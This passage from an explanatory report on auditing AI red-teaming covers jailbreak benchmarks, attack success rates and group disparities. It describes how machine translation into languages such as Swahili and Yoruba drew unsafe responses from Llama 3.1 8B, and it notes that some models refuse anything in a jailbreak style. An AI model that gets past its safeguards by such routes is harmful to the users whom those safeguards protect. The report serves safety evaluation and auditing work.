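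Selection can also favour or penalise a particular model. One of the eight models in the final test, Qwen2.5 7B, had helped to generate the prompts for one jailbreak technique and was one of the three models used to choose the settings. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it look more vulnerable than it is. Similarly, if a red team developed its prompts for group A on the model under test and its prompts for group B on another model, group A's prompts would probably work better, even if the model treated both groups alike.

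A red-team set can also understate the failure rate. Three of the five large models in the jailbreak benchmark gave fewer unsafe responses to the modified prompts than to the originals. Maple and colleagues suggest that some models may detect the style of a jailbreak and refuse it regardless of the request. Developers can also train their models on public prompts, which is why MLCommons keeps AILuminate's official set confidential. An auditor therefore cannot correct a red-team failure rate by always adjusting it downward.

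AILuminate relies less on prompts that had already made models fail, because MLCommons commissioned new ones from three suppliers. These prompts are spread evenly over the hazards and over naive and more knowledgeable users, which is not the mix of requests that a product receives. If users in one group more often ask about a hazard that the model handles badly, the overall rate on AILuminate will not reflect that difference.

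### Languages and users that the set leaves out

Failures may be concentrated among users whom the red-team set does not cover. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) draws a comparison with pulse oximeters, devices that measure blood oxygen through the skin. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. Years later, a study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Testing more light-skinned people would have made the calibration more precise without revealing the problem.

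Gaikwad ran a small test of the same idea on Llama 3.1 8B, using 75 HarmBench requests in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe responses in English and 35 in the other languages.

| Language | Unsafe responses out of 75 | Exact P value against English |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | |
| Swahili | 8 | 0.008 |
| Bengali | 8 | 0.008 |
| Hindi | 7 | 0.016 |
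| Yoruba | 7 | 0.016 |
| Tagalog | 5 | 0.063 |

Gaikwad reports a P value of 0.0013 from a test that pools all 375 translated prompts and treats them as independent, although they are translations of the same 75 requests. The P values in the table come from the exact test for matched pairs. Because English had no failures, every failure in another language is a discordant pair in English's favor. After Holm's correction for five comparisons, all the differences except Tagalog's remain significant.

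Some of the difference may still come from the translations or the automated judge. For instance, no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba labels. Gaikwad presents the result as proof that such failures exist, not as a measurement of how common they are. An auditor who used only the English prompts would have reported a clean result, with an upper limit of 3.9% that applied only to English.

Gaikwad also argues that automated red-teaming cannot close this gap alone. Software can search a list of harms more thoroughly than people can, but it will not detect that the list omits a harm specific to a particular country or community. That is a reason to involve people who know how each group uses the product. The limitation may not be permanent, since developers could also have a model propose new categories of harm. Gaikwad says the argument would fail if an automated system confined to an English-centred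 list found such harms as often as local evaluators do.

Red-team prompts also differ from everyday ones. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 for similarity in wording to one another and 0.057 for similarity to the real queries. Some difference is inevitable, because most people aren't asking for anything harmful. A comparison with real harmful requests would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them. Without one, an auditor cannot tell whether a red-team set resembles the misuse it is meant to represent.

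### When two success rates are comparable

Red teams usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that produced an unsafe response. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together make a comparison of these rates meaningful:

- *conceptual coherence*: the underlying quantities that the two rates estimate must be worth comparing;
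- *measurement validity*: each observed rate must be a valid measurement of its underlying quantity.

They wrote the conditions for comparing models or attack techniques, but both apply equally to groups of users.

A common failure of conceptual coherence is to compare success rates that count attempts differently. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one technique succeeded on 89% of prompts with 392 tries at each, and another succeeded on 31% with one try at each. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. In their own experiment on Llama 2 7B, unmodified prompts had a success rate of 83% when a prompt counted as successful if any of 50 responses was unsafe. An earlier study had reported 31% for the same prompts with one response each, although it used a different judge and different settings.

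Unequal effort across groups can have the same effect in an audit. Suppose a red team counts a request as a failure if any attempt at it succeeds. The table shows how making more attempts for one group than another can create a gap between them or hide one.

| | Failure rate per attempt | Attempts per request | Requests counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| False gap: group A | 1% | 10 | 10% |
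| False gap: group B | 1% | 50 | 40% |
| Hidden gap: group A | 1% | 50 | 40% |
| Hidden gap: group B | 5% | 10 | 40% |

Effort also includes skill, which is harder to measure. Kaur points out that a tester who sends 100 prompts, adjusting each one in response to the last answer, has completed one trial, not 100. If one tester works on group A and another on group B, the audit has a single trial per group, and a difference in results could come from the testers. It is better for each tester to spend equal time on both groups, in random order. The auditor can then compare each tester's two results as a matched pair. This would require at least six testers, just as an exact test needs six discordant pairs.

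A red-team set gives a valid measurement only if its prompts represent the requests the auditor cares about. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 prompts that its creators had written to break AI companies' usage policies, but one only asked how to use adult dating apps successfully. The researchers judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for just one of ten prompts about political activities. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

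Harmless prompts in a red-team set can create a gap in measured failure rates if they are more common for one group. Suppose a model fails on 5% of truly harmful requests for both groups, but a tenth of group B's prompts and none of group A's are actually harmless, and the model answers all the harmless ones. Group B's measured failure rate would be 14.5%, compared with 5% for group A.

Validity also depends on the judge, whose errors can create a measured gap between groups even if it is equally accurate for both. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%.

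To meet both conditions, they recommend that researchers specify what counts as success, which harmful goals the test should represent, and what resources the attacker has. An auditor comparing groups should set the same three specifications for every group before testing, then check a sample of each group's prompts and labels.

### What a single matched failure proves

Chouldechova and colleagues do not extend their criticism to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof", because showing that a failure can happen requires no success rate. The same reasoning applies to group disparities. If a model reliably gives an unsafe response when a request concerns group B and refuses the otherwise identical request about group A, it treats the groups unequally in that case, even if the prompt is atypical and took a long time to find.

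The auditor has to reproduce the failure. In *The Instability of Safety*, between 18% and 28% of harmful prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) over 20 runs. Between 5% and 12% did so even at temperature 0, partly because the judge was inconsistent. If a model fails on a borderline request half the time for both groups, a single matched test will show a failure for group B alone a quarter of the time.

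An auditor can check an apparent disparity by running each version of the prompt ten more times, leaving out the run that led to the discovery. If group A has no failures, group B needs at least five for the difference to be significant by Fisher's exact test. An auditor who checks many promising pairs should also correct for multiple comparisons. The auditor should then vary the names and the wording, in case the model was reacting to something other than the group. In Vohra's study of medical images, changing "mole" to "lesion" removed a large disparity.

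A reproduced failure can disprove a developer's claim that the model never treats the groups differently, but not a claim that their failure rates are within 2 points of each other, because a failure on one request in a thousand would fit within that margin. It also does not show which group the model treats worse overall, because a red team that looked only for failures affecting group B would miss similar ones affecting group A.

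A red team can also make a clean result more informative by searching well. Kaur describes a hypothetical campaign that finds a failure 90% of the time in an unacceptable model and 10% of the time in an acceptable one. If that campaign finds nothing, the result is nine times as likely if the model is acceptable. A fixed set would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A campaign that found failures equally often in both kinds of model would provide no evidence about which kind was being tested.

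Kaur therefore recommends testing the procedure on a model known to have the problem. An auditor of group disparities could instruct a test model to protect group B less well and see how often the red team notices. The auditor would also need to run the campaign on a model that treats the groups equally, to find out how often the team reports a disparity that isn't there.

Red-team findings also help auditors decide where to sample. Suppose the overall failure rates are again 0.2% for group A and 1% for group B, but the whole gap comes from one subject that accounts for 10% of harmful requests. On that subject, the model fails on 0.2% of requests for group A and 8.2% for group B. An auditor who sampled from all harmful requests would need 1,462 prompts per group to detect the gap. If the red team had found several matched failures on the subject, the auditor could sample it directly and would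 need only about 100 prompts per group.

Those prompts should be new and drawn the same way for both groups, because including the red team's successful prompts would inflate the failure rates. The result would apply only to that subject. To estimate its effect on the overall gap, the auditor would multiply the 8-point difference by the subject's share of real harmful requests, which gives 0.8 points here. That share has to come from data on how people use the product, since the creators of a red-team set choose how many prompts to include on each subject.
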